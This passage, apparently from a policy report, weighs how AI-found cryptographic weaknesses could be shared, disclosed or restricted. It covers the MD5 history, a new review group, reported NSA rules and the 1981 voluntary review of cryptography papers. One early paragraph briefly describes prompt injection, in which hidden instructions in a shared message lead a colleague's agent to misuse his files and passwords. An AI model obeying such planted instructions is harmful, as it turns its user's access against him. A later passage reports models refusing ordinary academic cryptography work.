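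The groups' libraries would form a network in which anyone could search for a result and build on it. However, groups may define the same word differently. Suppose one library's graphs (points joined by lines) may include a line from a point to itself, and another's may not. The statement that a graph with three points has at most three lines is then true in the second library and false in the first, where the maximum is six. The plan includes a way to detect when two groups have formalized the same result with different definitions, but somebody would still have to know which version a user needs.

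Groups would also remain dependent on companies for the best models, and a provider's terms may forbid members from sharing personal subscriptions. Sharing also creates security risks. Someone could hide instructions in a message, and a colleague's agent could read and obey them, using the colleague's files and passwords. The system exists only as an early prototype, Stemma, which Cosme Llópez illustrates with an invented example. Nobody knows how well it would work for a real group. The system would do little to change misuse, because attackers can already run agents in private and their power comes mostly from the model.

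### Disclosing a weakness that nobody can patch

Wider access to AI doesn't help people who rely on encryption that somebody has secretly broken. They need to hear about the weakness, preferably before an attacker finds it.

When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they usually tell its maker privately, set a deadline (often 90 days), and publish once a fix is available. This works because one company can write the fix and send it to everyone. When the weakness is in an algorithm's mathematics, every user has to replace the algorithm, which takes far longer than 90 days. But keeping the weakness secret for several years gives other people time to find it. Even naming the algorithm without describing the weakness helps them, because they then know where to look.

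The history of MD5, a method of reducing a file to a short fingerprint, shows how slow replacement can be. In 2004 the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues made two different files with the same fingerprint. In 2008 other researchers used this weakness to forge a certificate that web browsers would trust. In 2012 investigators found that the spyware Flame had used a similar trick to pass itself off as a Microsoft update. Publication had given careful users eight years to replace MD5, but even Microsoft had not finished doing so.

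The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) appeared in November 2026 to help with such cases. It reviews new attacks and advises on how to disclose them, communicate with the people affected, and prepare for the next one. Its 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity, include Dan Boneh of Stanford and Nadia Heninger of the University of California, San Diego. Most work at universities in the United States and Europe, and none lists a Chinese institution. Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that Stephen Weis of Anthropic announced the group but said it was independent of the company.

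The group's first case was Anthropic's published research on lattices. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the company gave the results to several members on November 16, two weeks before publication. The members estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the current post-quantum standards with this attack. They expected the attack to improve soon, but still advised organizations to keep moving to those standards. Without this advice, readers might have taken the theoretical result as a reason to wait.

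The group also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker must break all of them. If each of two schemes had a 5% chance of failing over 20 years, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. The real chance is probably higher because the same AI system might find flaws in both.

Its most useful request may be that AI companies also report which systems resisted their attacks, and how much effort they put in. Suppose experts think a scheme has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw, and a company's search would find such a flaw four times out of five. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. At present, usually only the company knows about the failed search.

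CIRG can review only what companies choose to show it, and its November statement doesn't cover the secret findings. Otto notes that the group hasn't explained how it selects cases or whether it has any formal authority. Some members also have a stake in the group's conclusions. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, for example, helped design the two lattice standards that it assessed, though this also makes him exceptionally well qualified to judge them.

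Full disclosure is easiest when nobody uses the broken system yet, as with HAWK, where Anthropic published its attack with all the technical details and working code. For systems in use, outsiders could test a company's claim to have found a weakness without learning its method. CIRG could create a secret key for a shortened version of the algorithm, one still too strong for any known attack, and ask the company to recover it. If the company succeeded, the public would have some idea of how serious the weakness was.

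Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk. He also wants NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government, but NIST's December 3 statement named no algorithms. He fears that organizations without clear information will replace their encryption in a panic and knock important systems offline.

### The restrictions the NSA was reportedly weighing

The NSA was considering three rules, according to two unnamed sources in the Reuters story that Geo News carried:

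- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Commercial users of AI would face limits on finding weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings.

Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements, or who would enforce them.

Critics tend to underestimate the case for such rules. A practical attack on common encryption would be a weapon, and a private company would have to protect it from foreign intelligence services. Clearances would screen the people who could steal it. Limits on customers could stop a criminal from renting, for a few dollars, skills that used to require a team of specialists. A first look would let the government replace its most sensitive systems before the attack became public. VandeHei adds that the NSA is the only federal agency with the expertise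 and staff to deal with an unexpected encryption crisis.

Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, reports that Anthropic now forbids its customers from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography or to solve the mathematical problems behind it. The company expects this to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but acknowledges that the safeguards may also block the design of new cryptography and some research in number theory and complexity theory. The percentage is small because few people do this work, but the safeguards could block most of the requests those people need to make.

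Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, says models are refusing to help his colleagues with ordinary academic work that the models would have helped with only weeks earlier. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions that startups and independent researchers won't get. He also reports a more drastic suggestion from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to reserve some dangerous AI capabilities, including breaking encryption, for government institutions and national laboratories.

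Critics object that this would give one agency a monopoly. If only cleared researchers can look for weaknesses, and the NSA sees every finding first, then an agency whose job includes breaking codes decides what everyone else learns. Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that consumers, businesses and the government itself would be less safe if fewer people could look for flaws. One of his examples is the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993. It would have encrypted phone calls while government agencies held the keys needed to listen in. The NSA had helped design the system, but an outside researcher, Matt Blaze of AT&T, showed publicly that a user could keep the encryption and disable the government's access. The chip checked the data needed for that access with a code only 16 bits long, so a forger had to try at most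 about 65,000 possibilities.

The other main objection is that foreign laboratories will continue the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that nobody can count on keeping mathematical discoveries within national borders or a handful of companies. She supports caution in disclosing dangerous discoveries but opposes slowing discovery. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and she wrote before Reuters reported the proposed rules. If she is right, the NSA's monopoly would cover only American discoveries. The agency and its foreign rivals might all know about a weakness while American banks and hospitals did not.

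This objection is strong against clearances and a research pause. If Chinese models are only 90 days behind, as one of Reuters' sources suggested, an American pause of that length would erase the lead without slowing Chinese research, unless that research depends on stolen American work. Clearances would also force American companies to seek exemptions for their foreign experts or keep them off key projects. The objection is weaker against limits on customers, because a Chinese laboratory doesn't need Claude, but an extortion gang that can't train its own model might, at least until open models catch up.

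The legal basis for these proposals is unclear, as Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) points out. American law treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, but no comparable law covers mathematics. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that licensing rules for encryption source code violated freedom of speech. The appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide.

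Informal pressure avoids such challenges. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". A company can refuse a private request or go to court, but a researcher who loses access to a model as a result may never learn of the request.

### Voluntary review in the 1980s

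The NSA faced a similar problem in the late 1970s, when university researchers began to publish serious work on cryptography. In 1978 the government ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret after he applied for a patent on it. His university protested, and the government soon withdrew the order. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then sought an understanding with academics. The American Council on Education convened a Public Cryptography Study Group, whose members included researchers from the main scientific societies and the NSA's general counsel.

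In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial. Authors could send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes. If an author disagreed, a committee of five would give an opinion. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose three from names supplied by the National Academy of Sciences. Authors could ignore both the agency and the committee. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he opposed any restraint on academic research.

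Some researchers sent in papers and others declined. The NSA seldom objected, academic cryptography kept growing, and the arrangement gradually fell out of use. Companies had less freedom in practice. In 1989 Xerox showed the NSA a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on two new ciphers. The agency asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. A reviewer passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

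The 1981 agreement covered publication and left people free to do the research, which is the distinction Goldwasser makes. That was its best feature, and it would still work today. But the agreement depended on authors who could refuse. A professor in 1981 could carry on with pen and paper, whereas a researcher today can't overrule a model that declines to help. The companies that own the models are in a position more like Xerox's. Reviewers would also have far more to read, since OpenAI alone released 722 manuscripts on one day in October. A delay is easier to defend now than it was for Merkle's ciphers, which were meant to protect messages, because the findings now in dispute weaken systems that people already use.

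A modern version could let companies keep looking for weaknesses but have them report serious ones to a panel of officials and independent cryptographers, which would set a date for warning the public. The NSA would still learn of a weakness early, but it could not keep it secret indefinitely. Foreign laboratories and companies that stayed out would not have to report what they found.

### The options side by side

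The table assumes that each proposal works as its supporters intend. The last row applies the 1981 agreement to AI companies' findings.

| Option | Who gains access | Who can block | What misuse remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Universal Machine | Mathematicians everywhere | Nobody, once people have the weights | Anyone with enough hardware can look for attacks |
| Public computing | Researchers the facility accepts | Its staff, and companies whose models it rents | Users can disguise their purpose |
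| Self-hosted systems | Groups with computers or subscriptions | Companies that provide the models | About the same as now |
| Review by CIRG | The public, to expert assessments | Companies that withhold findings | A holder can exploit a weakness before reporting it |
| Security clearances | Cleared staff | The US government | Foreign laboratories and cleared insiders |
| Limits on commercial users | Nobody new | AI companies | The companies themselves, and users of open or foreign models |
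| First look for the NSA | The NSA | The NSA, if it can delay publication | The agency can exploit a weakness or lose it to thieves |
| Voluntary review | Readers, after a delay | Nobody formally | Holders who don't take part |
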